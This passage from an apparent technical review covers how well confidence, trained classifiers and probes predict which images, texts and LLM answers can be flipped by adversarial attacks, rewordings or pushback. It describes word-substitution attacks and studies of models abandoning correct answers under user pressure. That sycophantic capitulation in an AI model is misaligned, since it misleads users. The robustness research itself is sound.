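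An AUROC of 0.630 is above chance but too low to be very useful in practice. The classifier was trained on fewer than 200 images, each represented by 3,584 numbers, while Raina and Gales used 10,000 images for each seen model, so a larger training set might improve it. The attack also had to produce one particular wrong description, whereas the attacks used to measure input margins only had to change the output. An image that is hard to get misdescribed as a coconut could still be easy to get misdescribed as something else.

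## Predicting which texts can be flipped

A vulnerability classifier can find attackable texts much better than confidence does if the adversary uses the same attack that produced the classifier's training labels, but it can be useless against a different attack. Raina and Gales report both results in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, which applies their image method to short texts. The second problem did not appear in their image study, where classifiers trained on FGSM margins also found images that were attackable under PGD.

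### Each attack has its own input margin

An adversary can shrink a change to an image until it only just flips the prediction. This isn't possible with text, because an attack replaces whole words and can produce only a limited number of altered texts. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between texts. If distance is the number of replaced words, "a good film" is equally far from "a great film" and "a bad film", although only the first replacement roughly keeps the meaning.

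Recent attacks try to preserve meaning in two ways. They restrict individual replacements, for example by leaving common words such as "the" unchanged or requiring the same part of speech. They also limit how far the meaning of the whole text can move, often measured as 1 − h·h′, where h and h′ are embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the original and altered texts, scaled to length one. TextFooler chooses replacements from words with similar embeddings, BAE from a language model's suggestions, and PWWS from the dictionary WordNet.

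Raina and Gales define the input margin of a text x as

d(x) = min { G(x, x′) : x′ ∈ A(x), ŷ(x′) ≠ ŷ(x) },

where A(x) is the set of altered texts that the attack's rules permit, and G is the attack's distance. If no permitted text changes the prediction, the margin is infinite and the text counts as robust.

Unlike the definition for images, this one gives different true margins for two text attacks with different rules or distances. Under the ℓ∞ distance, FGSM and PGD search the same set of altered images, so both estimate the same true margin. For text, suppose that only one synonym would flip a film review. If WordNet lists that synonym but a language model doesn't suggest it, the review can be attackable under PWWS and robust under BAE, and both labels are correct.

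The thresholds also differ between attacks. For TextFooler, Raina and Gales call a text attackable if its margin is below 0.15 and robust if its margin is above 0.35. Margins are much smaller for BAE because it limits only the distance between whole texts, while TextFooler also limits the distance between swapped words. Raina and Gales therefore lower the attackable threshold to 0.03 for BAE.

### Results with the attack used in training

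The experiments use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains film reviews labelled positive or negative, and Twitter Emotions, which contains tweets labelled with one of six emotions. BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa are the seen models and Electra is the target. All four are transformer networks with about 110 million parameters. The vulnerability classifiers have the same architecture as the image classifiers, but are trained on only 872 reviews or 2,000 tweets, compared with 10,000 images.

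These are the best F1 scores for Electra in the four settings of the image study, with TextFooler margins as the ground truth:

| Texts to find | SST: target confidence | SST: seen confidence | SST: classifier | Twitter: target confidence | Twitter: seen confidence | Twitter: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable, all | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.461 | 0.457 | 0.457 | 0.516 |
| Attackable, universal | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
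| Attackable, specific | 0.165 | 0.165 | 0.130 | 0.220 | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| Attackable, very specific | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.052 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| Robust, all | 0.448 | 0.449 | 0.476 | 0.099 | 0.102 | 0.220 |
| Robust, universal | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.302 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| Robust, specific | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.348 | 0.088 | 0.082 | 0.206 |
| Robust, very specific | 0.126 | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.053 |

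For universally attackable texts, the classifier scores 0.281 on SST, against 0.110 for the better baseline, and 0.435 on Twitter, against 0.300. Both leads are much larger than those for universally attackable images. At most 5.4% of the SST test reviews (about 99) are universally attackable, because a method's best F1 cannot be lower than the F1 from flagging every text. With so few texts, chance could move a score by about 0.04, much less than the classifier's 0.171 lead.

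Raina and Gales write that the classifier "performs best in all evaluation settings" at finding attackable texts, but in their results target confidence beats it in the specific setting on SST (0.165 to 0.130), and both baselines narrowly beat it in the very specific setting on Twitter. These differences are small enough to be chance. They also occur where a classifier with no access to Electra should do worst, so they don't weaken the main result.

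The baselines are weaker than they look. If 28.9% of the SST reviews were robust for Electra, flagging every review would score 0.448, the same as using target confidence. The lowest scores for the universal and specific groups are what flagging every review would score if those groups made up 8.5% and 20.5% of the reviews. Together the two groups contain all the robust reviews, and their shares add up to about 29%, which matches the first figure. The simplest explanation is that confidence did not help identify robust reviews. The scores for attackable tweets fit the same pattern. Confidence helps slightly with attackable reviews, scoring 0.244 compared with at most 0.22 for flagging everything.

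The definition of the margin suggests why. Whether TextFooler can flip a review depends partly on whether the important words have close synonyms, and the model's output on the unaltered review contains little information about that. The classifier receives an encoding of the wording itself, so it could learn which kinds of wording give an attack many options. This is a guess. Training a classifier on the words alone, without any of the seen models' encodings, would test it directly.

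### Results with an unseen attack

Raina and Gales then tested the same trained classifiers, using BAE attacks to determine which texts were attackable. For universally attackable reviews, the classifier and both confidence baselines each score 0.555. On Twitter, the three scores are between 0.582 and 0.583.

The paper doesn't give the share of attackable texts, but the flag-everything formula gives a score of 0.555 if 38% of the reviews were universally attackable, and 0.582 if 41% of the tweets were. This suggests that no threshold beat flagging every text for any of the three predictors. Shares of 38% and 41% would also be far above the 5.4% limit for TextFooler on SST, even though the lower BAE threshold was meant to give a comparable number of attackable texts.

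The predictors may still have had some information even though they only tied with this baseline. Leaving a group of texts unflagged raises F1 only if the share of attackable texts in that group is below half the current F1, or about 28% here. If 30% of the lowest-scoring reviews and 45% of the highest-scoring ones were attackable, the ranking would contain some information, but flagging everything would still give the best F1. Such a weak signal would have shown up in the AUROC.

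Robustness transferred a little better. For universally robust reviews under BAE, the classifier scores 0.250 and seen confidence 0.129, and Raina and Gales suggest that robust texts may be similar across attacks. The Twitter scores are too low to confirm this, at 0.002 for the classifier and 0.001 for seen confidence. Flagging every tweet would also score 0.001 if one tweet in 2,000 were universally robust.

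The failure on attackable texts is unsurprising because the two attacks' margins are only weakly correlated. On the seen models, the Spearman correlation between TextFooler and BAE margins ranges from 0.026 to 0.165, whereas the corresponding correlations with FGSM for images were all at least 0.82. Even a perfect predictor of TextFooler margins would therefore rank texts nearly at random by BAE margin.

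Raina and Gales also ran TextFooler, BAE, PWWS and an improved genetic algorithm on the SST test set, with each attack's default limits. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that an attack flips:

| Attack | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | Electra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| BAE | 63.9% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| PWWS | 78.2% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
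| Genetic algorithm | 80.6% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| At least one of the four | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |

The four attacks together flipped 96.1% of BERT's texts. They would have flipped 80.7%, the rate of the best single attack, if the same texts had resisted every attack, and 99.7% if the attacks had succeeded independently. The result is much closer to independence, but 3.9% of texts escaped all four attacks instead of the expected 0.3%, so some texts do resist attacks in general.

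Raina and Gales attribute the disagreement to the different sets of replacements that the attacks permit. Imperfect search may also contribute. Each attack can miss the smallest permitted change, and random errors in both sets of margins would lower the correlation even if the true margins agreed. The study doesn't separate the two causes. A more thorough search would improve the labels if the cause is imperfect search, but not if it is the different sets of replacements.

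Training a predictor on several attacks can help little under the default limits on how much an attack may change a text. Under those limits, an adversary who can choose among the four attacks flips about 97% of texts, so flagging every text already scores 0.985. A predictor can help only under tighter limits, which make sense anyway because the default ones often lead to unnatural text.

### Rewording a question put to a language model

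Few recent studies of large language models test predictors against an adversary who searches for the worst possible wording. Most use a fixed set of rewordings, or a fixed message that disputes the model's answer, and record which answers change. Multiple-choice questions allow a fairly direct comparison with image classifiers because the logits for the answer letters take the place of class logits, so confidence, entropy and the logit margin are defined the same way.

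Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, tested whether the logit margin predicts which correct answers fail after a rewording. They used 500 exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, with six published rewordings of each, on two open models:

| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly before rewording | 399 | 428 |
| Rewordings that led to a wrong answer | 193 of 2,394 | 185 of 2,568 |
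| AUROC of the logit margin | 0.869 | 0.787 |
| AUROC of a three-feature classifier | 0.953 | 0.910 |

The logit margin is therefore fairly informative without any training. The classifier adds two features: how far the rewording moves the model's hidden state (the numbers an inner layer computes) at one layer, and how much this displacement grows over the next few layers. Both can be computed only once the rewording is known. For Qwen, the second requires running the reworded question through 54 of the model's 64 layers, which is most of the computation needed to get its answer. The higher AUROC therefore measures how well the classifier detects whether a known rewording flips the answer.

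Part of the classifier's advantage over the margin comes from distinguishing between rewordings of the same question. The margin is computed on the original question, so it can identify a fragile question but not which of the six rewordings will flip the answer. Qwen failed on at least one rewording of 93 questions, but passed on at least one other rewording of 92 of them. An adversary who could choose the worst of the six would flip 23% of Qwen's correct answers, compared with 8% for an average rewording.

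The three-feature classifier doesn't always beat the logit margin alone. Hu and colleagues took the classifier trained on MMLU and applied it, without retraining, to Qwen's answers on ReClor, a set of reading and logic questions. It had an AUROC of 0.926, while the logit margin alone had 0.956. A variant that uses the later displacement instead of the growth ratio reached 0.978, but they developed it for Qwen after seeing the first result. Only 15 of the 604 rewordings caused failures, so these differences may not mean much. They also tried to improve on the margin with a first-order estimate, which used gradients halfway through Qwen to predict how much of the margin a rewording would remove. On MMLU, the estimate's AUROC was 0.683, well below the margin's.

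It is also unclear whether the MMLU rewordings keep the question the same. An AI-assisted check of 600 of them accepted only 261 under a strict criterion. The classifier performed equally well on those 261, but Hu and colleagues don't report how well the margin alone performed on them.

Sadanandan and Behzadan found a similar level of accuracy in a medical task. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), they asked MedGemma-4B, a model that reads images and text, yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays and reworded each question about five times. Entropy predicted which answers would flip under at least one rewording with an AUROC of 0.823 on 861 questions from one hospital dataset and 0.821 on 196 from another. For a second model, LLaVA-RAD-7B, the AUROC was 0.83. Because each question has only two possible answers, confidence and the logit margin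 would rank the questions in the same order as entropy.

Sadanandan and Behzadan trained a version of MedGemma to answer consistently, which cut the share of unstable answers from 74% to 13%. Withholding the 20% of this version's answers with the highest entropy reduced the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7% among the remaining answers. By these figures, the withheld answers included about 62% of all flips, but most of them (also about 62%) wouldn't have flipped.

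A predictor can have a high AUROC because the model is poor. LLaVA-RAD without additional training answered "yes" to 90% of the questions, and entropy predicted its flips with an AUROC of 0.95. A model that nearly always gives the same answer rarely flips, and its few flips are easy to predict because they occur where it is least certain.

*FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the idea that a correct answer with a small logit margin is fragile. During training, it penalizes probability assigned to wrong options when the margin, measured on altered inputs, is below a buffer. The paper reports accuracy and the total amount of fragile probability, so it doesn't show how well the margin predicts individual flips. It sets the buffer separately for each model and task because raw margins vary too much for one value to work everywhere. The detection thresholds for image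 networks varied in the same way.

### Pressure to change an answer

Confidence predicts flips much less well when the added text asserts a wrong answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, asked six open models questions from seven datasets, then inserted six lines asserting the model's most probable wrong option and asked again. This flipped 66.5% of the correct answers, while asking the model to check its answer flipped 10.3%. Initial confidence predicted the flips caused by the inserted lines with a median AUROC of 0.62 across combinations of model and dataset, with a range from below chance to about 0.9.

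Even among answers with an initial confidence above 0.99, between 52% and 70% flipped. That confidence implies a logit margin of more than log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, which the inserted lines must have overcome in most of these cases.

The size of that shift may explain why confidence predicts flips well after a rewording and badly under pressure. An answer flips if the shift against it is larger than its lead. When the typical shift is small, only answers with small leads are at risk, and the logit margin identifies them. When the shift exceeds most leads, the outcome depends mainly on how much the shift varies between questions, and the model's output on the original question doesn't measure that variation. Local sensitivity causes the same problem for images.

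Sampling the same question many times gives another measure of uncertainty. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, sampled answers from seven models, including GPT-5.4, 50 or 100 times per question. A simulated user then suggested a new wrong option. These are the average rates at which the models switched to it:

| Questions | Same answer in every sample | Answers varied |
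|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switch more often when they are uncertain, but how much more depends heavily on the model and subject. On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B switched in 7.0% of cases where its answers had all agreed and 77.2% of cases where they had varied. For GPT-5.4 on medical diagnosis, the figures were 16.6% and 18.1%.

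Even for Llama, which had a large difference, flagging the questions on which its answers varied would catch only about a third of the switches. The model's overall switch rate of 9.9% implies that its answers varied on only about 4% of the economics questions, although 77% of those switched. The rates also include questions the model first answered wrongly, so they don't show how often uncertainty predicts the loss of a correct answer.

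Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found the same pattern in newer models. They tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories, and drew 21 verdicts per story to see how settled each model was. They compared how often a verdict changed with and without a line of pushback. In the ten models they pooled, the effect of a user's contrary opinion was about 40 percentage points larger on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. Yet in the three models that this opinion moved most, the stories with unanimous verdicts contributed about half of the total effect, because there were many more of them.

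The kind of pressure also matters, as the kind of attack does for text classifiers. Huang and Zhang used lines that asserted the opposite verdict and lines that only challenged the model's answer. Models ranked similarly in their tendency to change verdicts under different lines of the same kind, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.88, but the average correlation between the two kinds was −0.01. Because these correlations compare models rather than stories, they are only indirect evidence about predicting individual flips. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports a similar contrast between a Qwen and a Llama model. Each abandoned a little over 40% of its correct answers under pushback, but the form of pushback that worked best on one was among the least effective on the other.

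A model's own statements of certainty are a mixed guide to which answers can be flipped. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models which hedged more or gave longer answers before a challenge were more likely to change them afterwards, though it presents these as correlations and not as a tested predictor. Numerical confidence seems less useful for separating fragile answers from stable ones, because models rarely state a low number. In one test from *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), an attack flipped 17.5% of correct answers and 37.5% of wrong ones, while average stated confidence fell only from 90.8 to 88.2.

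### Classifiers that read hidden states

The closest counterpart to a vulnerability classifier is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a language model's hidden states. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a probe directly with entropy. The researchers wrote physics problems in groups of four that differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. They used a computer algebra program to prove that the detail couldn't affect the answer. They called a group sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5, which cuts its probability by about 39% or more.

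Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of 140 groups. The probe read its hidden state at the end of the problem, before the model had produced any of its answer. With whole groups held out of training, the AUROCs were:

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe, averaged over the four versions | 0.760 |
| Probe, one version only | 0.747 |
| Classifier trained on entropy | 0.727 |
| Classifier trained on the words of the problem | 0.651 |

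The entropy classifier was trained on the same labels as the probe but uses only the model's output, so it is close to the control that the image studies lacked. It achieves most of the probe's advantage over chance without the hidden states. Mishra and colleagues consider the two predictors on par, and with 135 groups, an AUROC near 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.04. The single-version probe is the fairer comparison for advance warning, because averaging over four versions requires the altered problems.

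On 15 groups written after training, a probe had an AUROC of 0.820 overall but only 0.67 to 0.69 within each type of irrelevant detail. Some of the overall score must therefore come from telling the types apart. A model can also be sensitive to a detail without changing its answer. On the kinetic energy problem, Qwen gave the correct answer all four times even though its log-probability fell by 1.03.

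Sensitivity is partly shared between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 32 of the same 140 groups, and Qwen was also sensitive on 25 of those, compared with 16 expected by chance. Hu and colleagues found something similar with reworded exam questions, where a question's fragility for Qwen had a Spearman correlation of 0.44 with its fragility for Gemma. A probe or classifier trained on other models could therefore help predict which texts can be flipped for a new one, though probably less well than for image networks that share most of their attackable images.

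A probe's performance can also depend on the kind of pressure in its training data. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to recognise when a model was giving in to a user, either on facts or on opinions. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes tested on the kind they were trained on had AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.92. The fact probe fell to 0.61 on opinions, and the opinion probe to 0.70 on facts. Training on both kinds brought both scores to 0.92. On Gemma-3-12B, testing on the other kind lowered AUROC by only 0.06 and 0.07, so the dependence varies between models. The recovery after mixed training is encouraging for text classifiers that fail on an unseen attack, but it required examples of both kinds.

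These probes detect capitulation rather than forecast it from an unaltered question. A probe that reads the hidden state after the pressure is applied may learn to recognise the wording of the pressure instead of the model's weakness. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measured this effect in its own data, where episodes with opposite outcomes on the same question always involved different kinds of pressure. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) uses hidden states from early in a conversation to predict whether the model will later endorse a false claim. In one of its examples, the model corrects the claim, withstands three rounds of pushback and gives in on the fifth turn.

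## Predicting failure under ordinary changes such as rotation

Many of the language-model studies above used a fixed set of rewordings instead of searching for the worst one. Images can also change without anyone trying to mislead the model, such as when a camera tilts, an object is off centre, or fog settles on a road. Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, tried to predict which images a network will misclassify after such changes. In their tests, low confidence identified only a small share of the vulnerable images, while a classifier trained on the network's internal features identified most of them.

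Their target is neighbour accuracy. For an image x and m randomly altered copies of it, this is

a(x) = (number of correct predictions among x and its copies) / (m + 1).

They made each copy by rotating the image up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifting it up to 3 pixels (about a tenth of its width) horizontally and vertically. They call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below a cutoff, usually 0.75. If a network correctly classifies an image and 10 of its 15 copies, the neighbour accuracy is 11/16 = 0.69, so the image is weak.

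### The average case and the worst case

Neighbour accuracy is an average over random changes, whereas the input margin depends on the single most efficient one. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, reviews work on a more general average called probabilistic robustness. This is the probability that a change δ, drawn at random from a stated distribution, leaves the prediction as it was:

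PR(x) = P[ŷ(x + δ) = ŷ(x)].

An input can pass almost every random test and still be attackable. Image A, from the section on confidence, had a logit margin of 4 and a gradient with an ℓ1 norm of 400. An adversary with a budget of 8/255 can take up to 12.5 off that lead. Suppose that random noise instead shifts each of the 3,072 pixel values independently by up to 8/255. Some shifts raise the lead and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out. If all the derivatives have the same size, the standard deviation of the change in the lead is, to first order,

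(8/255) · 400 / √(3 · 3,072) ≈ 0.13.

The noise would have to land 30 standard deviations from its average to flip image A, so no realistic number of random tests would reveal the weakness.

Real networks show the same gap. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images that it classified correctly. Under uniform random noise of up to 8/255, its predictions stayed correct 99.3% of the time. Ten steps of PGD with the same budget left 6.3% of the images correctly classified. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a standard-trained ResNet-18 and found that 89.8% of correctly classified images stayed correctly classified under at least 99% of random changes of up to 0.03, yet AutoAttack left no test image correctly classified.

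The result of a random test also depends on the distribution of the noise. Wang and colleagues trained a generator of random noise to do as much damage as possible. At 8/255, survival fell from 99.3% to between 86.5% and 95.0%, depending on whether the generator could use the image's features or its class. They prove that the average under the most damaging permitted distribution lies between worst-case robustness and the average under any one permitted distribution. If every distribution is allowed, it equals the worst case, because one of those distributions puts all its probability on the adversary's change.

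If random noise within an attack budget flips an image, the image is attackable at that budget. But a 30-degree rotation can change many pixels by far more than 8/255, so an image that fails under many rotations could still have a large input margin. Zhao argues that ordinary use only requires keeping the risk of failure below an acceptable level, while the worst case matters for security. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies the average measure to medical images, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses it as a training goal that tolerates a small proportion of failures.

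### Two detectors for weak images

Zhong and colleagues tested three convolutional networks on each of three datasets: CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. On CIFAR-10, 42% of test images were weak at the 0.75 cutoff and 20% at a stricter cutoff of 0.50.

They first looked at where the weak images lie in feature space. For each image, they divided the distance to the centre of its own class by the distance to the nearest other class centre. A ratio close to 1 means the image lies about midway between two classes. For one CIFAR-10 network, the average ratio was 0.80 for weak images and 0.56 for strong ones, a difference of 1.04 standard deviations. If the ratios were normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, the ratio would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

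DeepRobust-W, the first detector, learns from such differences. It is a small fully connected network that takes the output of the target model's second-to-last layer as input and predicts whether an image is weak. Its training labels come from the neighbour accuracy of the target model's training images, computed from 50 altered copies of each. Once trained, it needs no altered copies to classify a new image. It resembles the vulnerability classifiers for adversarial attacks, but has access to the target model.

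DeepRobust-B, the second detector, needs only the target model's predictions. It makes 15 altered copies of a new image and measures how much the predictions agree, using the Simpson index

λ = Σ_k p_k²,

where p_k is the share of predictions for class k. Suppose that the model assigns two of five images to class A and three to class B. Then λ = 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If it assigns two to A, two to B and one to C, then λ = 0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.36. Complete agreement gives 1. The detector flags an image as weak if λ is below a threshold chosen on images with known neighbour accuracy.

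Among images with at least one misclassified version, the Spearman correlation between agreement (λ) and neighbour accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 0.98 across the nine networks. The networks tended to spread the copies of an image across more classes when its neighbour accuracy was lower.

### Results, and a baseline they omit

Zhong and colleagues compared both detectors with a confidence cutoff and with flagging the same number of images at random. They did not include the flag-everything baseline, but their counts and F1 scores imply how many images were weak, so it can be calculated. Averaged over the nine networks, the F1 scores were:

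| Method | Cutoff 0.75 | Cutoff 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| DeepRobust-W | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| DeepRobust-B | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Flag everything | about 0.62 | about 0.32 |

At the 0.75 cutoff, DeepRobust-W beats flagging every image by about 0.15. At the 0.50 cutoff its score is lower, but the margin is larger, about 0.29, because weak images are rarer there. The gain also varies between networks. On Fashion-MNIST with a VGG network, DeepRobust-W scores 0.864, but about 71% of the images are weak, so flagging every image would score 0.83.

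The confidence baseline scores far below the flag-everything baseline, which suggests a badly chosen cutoff. The CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet show how this happens:

| Method | Images flagged | Weak images among them | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 1,424 | 1,218 | 86% | 24% | 0.38 |
| DeepRobust-W | 4,608 | 3,844 | 83% | 75% | 0.79 |
| DeepRobust-B | 4,971 | 4,714 | 95% | 93% | 0.94 |
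| Flag everything | 10,000 | about 5,060 | 51% | 100% | 0.67 |

Confidence was slightly more precise than DeepRobust-W but found less than a third as many weak images.

### Whether confidence really fails

Zhong and colleagues attribute the low recall to images that the network classifies correctly, with high confidence, but that have poor neighbour accuracy. If "high" means above the cutoff, their results include at least 2,700 such images, because confidence missed about 3,800 weak images and the ResNet misclassified only about 1,070 of the 10,000 unaltered images.

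Confidence could still rank images well, with weak images scoring lower than strong ones, even if most of both groups lie above the cutoff. The paper describes the confidence cutoff only as pre-defined. When the neighbour-accuracy cutoff fell from 0.75 to 0.50, the number of images flagged by confidence fell from 1,424 to 375, so the confidence cutoff must have changed too. Perhaps 0.75 and 0.50 were also the confidence cutoffs. This would make sense if confidence directly estimated neighbour accuracy, but standard-trained networks are usually overconfident, so too few images would fall below the cutoff.

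Results at a single cutoff reveal little about how well a score ranks images. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, confidence caught 24% of weak images and wrongly flagged 4% of strong ones. Its AUROC would be 0.60 if it held no further information on either side of the cutoff, and 0.97 if it perfectly ordered the images on each side. For their own classifier, Zhong and colleagues did examine the trade-off between precision and recall. At the 0.50 cutoff, training it on more weak CIFAR-10 images raised recall from 52% to 70% but lowered precision from 66% to 54%.

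They also plot ROC curves, which avoid the problem of a fixed cutoff by showing recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The curves compare DeepRobust-B with confidence and random selection. For DeepRobust-B, the paper reports areas above 0.97 at the 0.75 cutoff and above 0.87 at the 0.50 cutoff. It gives no area for confidence and claims only that DeepRobust-B does much better than random selection, so the size of the advantage over confidence is unclear. The curves don't compare confidence with the trained classifier.

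The counts suggest that DeepRobust-W is better than confidence. To match it with 4,608 flags, confidence would need to flag another 3,184 images, and 82% of those would have to be weak. That is nearly the precision it had on the 1,424 least confident images. Only about 45% of all the remaining images are weak, so confidence could stay that precise over so many more images, but it is unlikely to.

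In an experiment in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, a small network learned to separate CIFAR-10 images with high and low robustness to random noise with 92% accuracy. The same kind of network separated images with high and low softmax probability with only 58% accuracy. The result shows that robustness to noise is easier to recognise from the image than softmax probability is. It doesn't show how well one predicts the other, because each network was trained to predict only one of them from the image.

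The size of the change may matter more than the choice of score. Kalita and Singh also tested whether stability under their mild changes helps identify misclassified images. For convolutional networks whose main layers were not trained further, stability had an AUROC 0.057 lower than confidence, although it took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among images with similar logit margins, how far the changes moved the logits predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

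Their target is misclassification, so the result doesn't directly test neighbour accuracy. But it fits the explanation suggested earlier for language models, that the logit margin identifies the inputs at risk only when the typical shift in the logits is small. Rotations of up to 30 degrees may shift the logits by more than most margins. Measuring the AUROC of the logit margin at several maximum rotation angles would test this.

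### A detector that samples its own target

DeepRobust-B's score of 0.97 isn't comparable with the others because DeepRobust-B uses the same changes that define the label. It rotates and shifts a new image within the same ranges and checks the predictions, so it estimates neighbour accuracy from a small sample.

The method is still useful. Processing 15 copies takes about half a millisecond per CIFAR-10 image, by the paper's timings. But an operator has to know in advance which changes to expect, and good performance on rotations doesn't imply good performance on fog.

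A sample of 15 is also too small to rule out uncommon failures. If all 15 copies keep their class, the probability that a random copy flips could still be as high as 18%, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 copies, the limit would be 0.03%. Zhao describes more efficient methods for rare failures, such as multi-level splitting, which estimates a very small probability by estimating a series of larger ones.

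The Simpson index also doesn't depend on which class is correct. If a model puts all the copies in the same wrong class, λ is 1 and the image appears strong, although its neighbour accuracy is 0. In the example with λ = 0.52, neighbour accuracy is 0.4 if A is the correct class and 0.6 if B is. At the 0.50 cutoff, the image is weak in the first case and strong in the second, but the detector can't distinguish them because λ is the same. At the 0.75 cutoff, the image is weak in both cases, so the ambiguity doesn't matter. This probably explains much of the detector's worse performance at the lower cutoff. The lower share of weak images can't fully explain it, because the reported lower limit on the area under the ROC curve also fell, and that area doesn't depend on prevalence.

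Neighbour accuracy seems to depend partly on the image, not just the network. It differed by less than 0.2 between any two networks for 60% of images on CIFAR-10, 76% on Fashion-MNIST and 81% on SVHN. Zhong and colleagues infer that robustness is largely independent of the model. These percentages are weaker evidence than they appear, because many images have a neighbour accuracy close to 1 on every network, which makes the differences small. The correlation between networks across the remaining images would be better evidence.

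### Rain and fog in a driving simulator

Zhong and colleagues tested DeepRobust-W on other changes by applying it to three networks that steer a simulated car. Each network takes an image from the car's front camera and outputs a steering angle. They made altered copies of the images, half with added rain and half with added fog. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from the recorded angle by more than a tolerance based on the network's average error on unaltered images. The test set contained 9,427 images.

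These are the F1 scores at the 0.75 cutoff, with flag-everything scores calculated from the published counts:

| Steering network | DeepRobust-W | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.417 | 0.28 |
| DAVE-2 | 0.541 | 0.37 |
| Epoch | 0.789 | 0.74 |

DeepRobust-W averages 0.582, compared with about 0.47 for flagging everything. Its highest score is for the Epoch network, but that is also its smallest improvement over flagging everything, which already scores well there because about 59% of the images are weak. The features contain some information about failures in rain and fog, but considerably less than a reader would expect from the headline figure of 78.9%. The networks are hard to compare because less accurate ones are given a wider tolerance.

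This test has no confidence baseline because the networks output an angle instead of class probabilities. DeepRobust-B, which uses the Simpson index, doesn't work either, because two predicted angles are almost never exactly equal and every image would have the same index. The variance of the angles could replace the index, but Zhong and colleagues consider it impractical for a moving car to process many altered copies of each frame.

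### How closely the average tracks the input margin

In the simplest case, the two targets rank inputs identically. For a linear model with two classes and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel value, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* gives

PR(x) = Φ(d(x)/σ),

where d(x) is the ℓ2 input margin and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A larger margin always means a higher chance of surviving the noise.

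The formula also shows why random tests need so much noise. Flipping even 2.3% of the copies requires σ to be half the input margin. The length of the noise is about σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values, or 55σ for a small colour image. At half the input margin, this makes the noise about 28 times as long as the adversary's smallest successful change. With much less noise, nearly all inputs have a probability close to 1, so sampling can't distinguish them.

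With more than two classes, an input with a larger input margin can fail more often under noise than one with a smaller margin, even for a linear model, because noise can push an input across any of several boundaries. Suppose one input has a single nearby boundary, 2σ away. It keeps its class in 97.7% of tests. Another input has nine boundaries, all at right angles to one another and each 2.2σ away. It keeps its class in only 0.986⁹ ≈ 88% of tests, so it fails about five times as often despite its larger margin.

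For deep networks, the same study treats each boundary as flat and calculates the probability from the estimated distances to all the boundaries, not only the nearest. These are the first-order distances from the section on confidence. The approximation was close when the noise was small, and remained accurate at higher noise levels for networks trained to have small gradients. It took 2 seconds for 50 images on a graphics processor, compared with 20 minutes for testing 10,000 noisy copies of each image. Its accuracy suggests that input margins and robustness to small noise should be related in deep networks too, though the study doesn't compare them image by image.

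A whole network can become more robust to random changes without becoming more robust to adversarial ones. In *PRBench*, training a ResNet-18 on randomly altered CIFAR-10 images raised the share of correctly classified images that stayed correctly classified under at least 99% of random changes from 89.8% to 94.9%, but accuracy under AutoAttack stayed at zero. Adversarial training with PGD improved both, raising the share to 98.0% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.3%.

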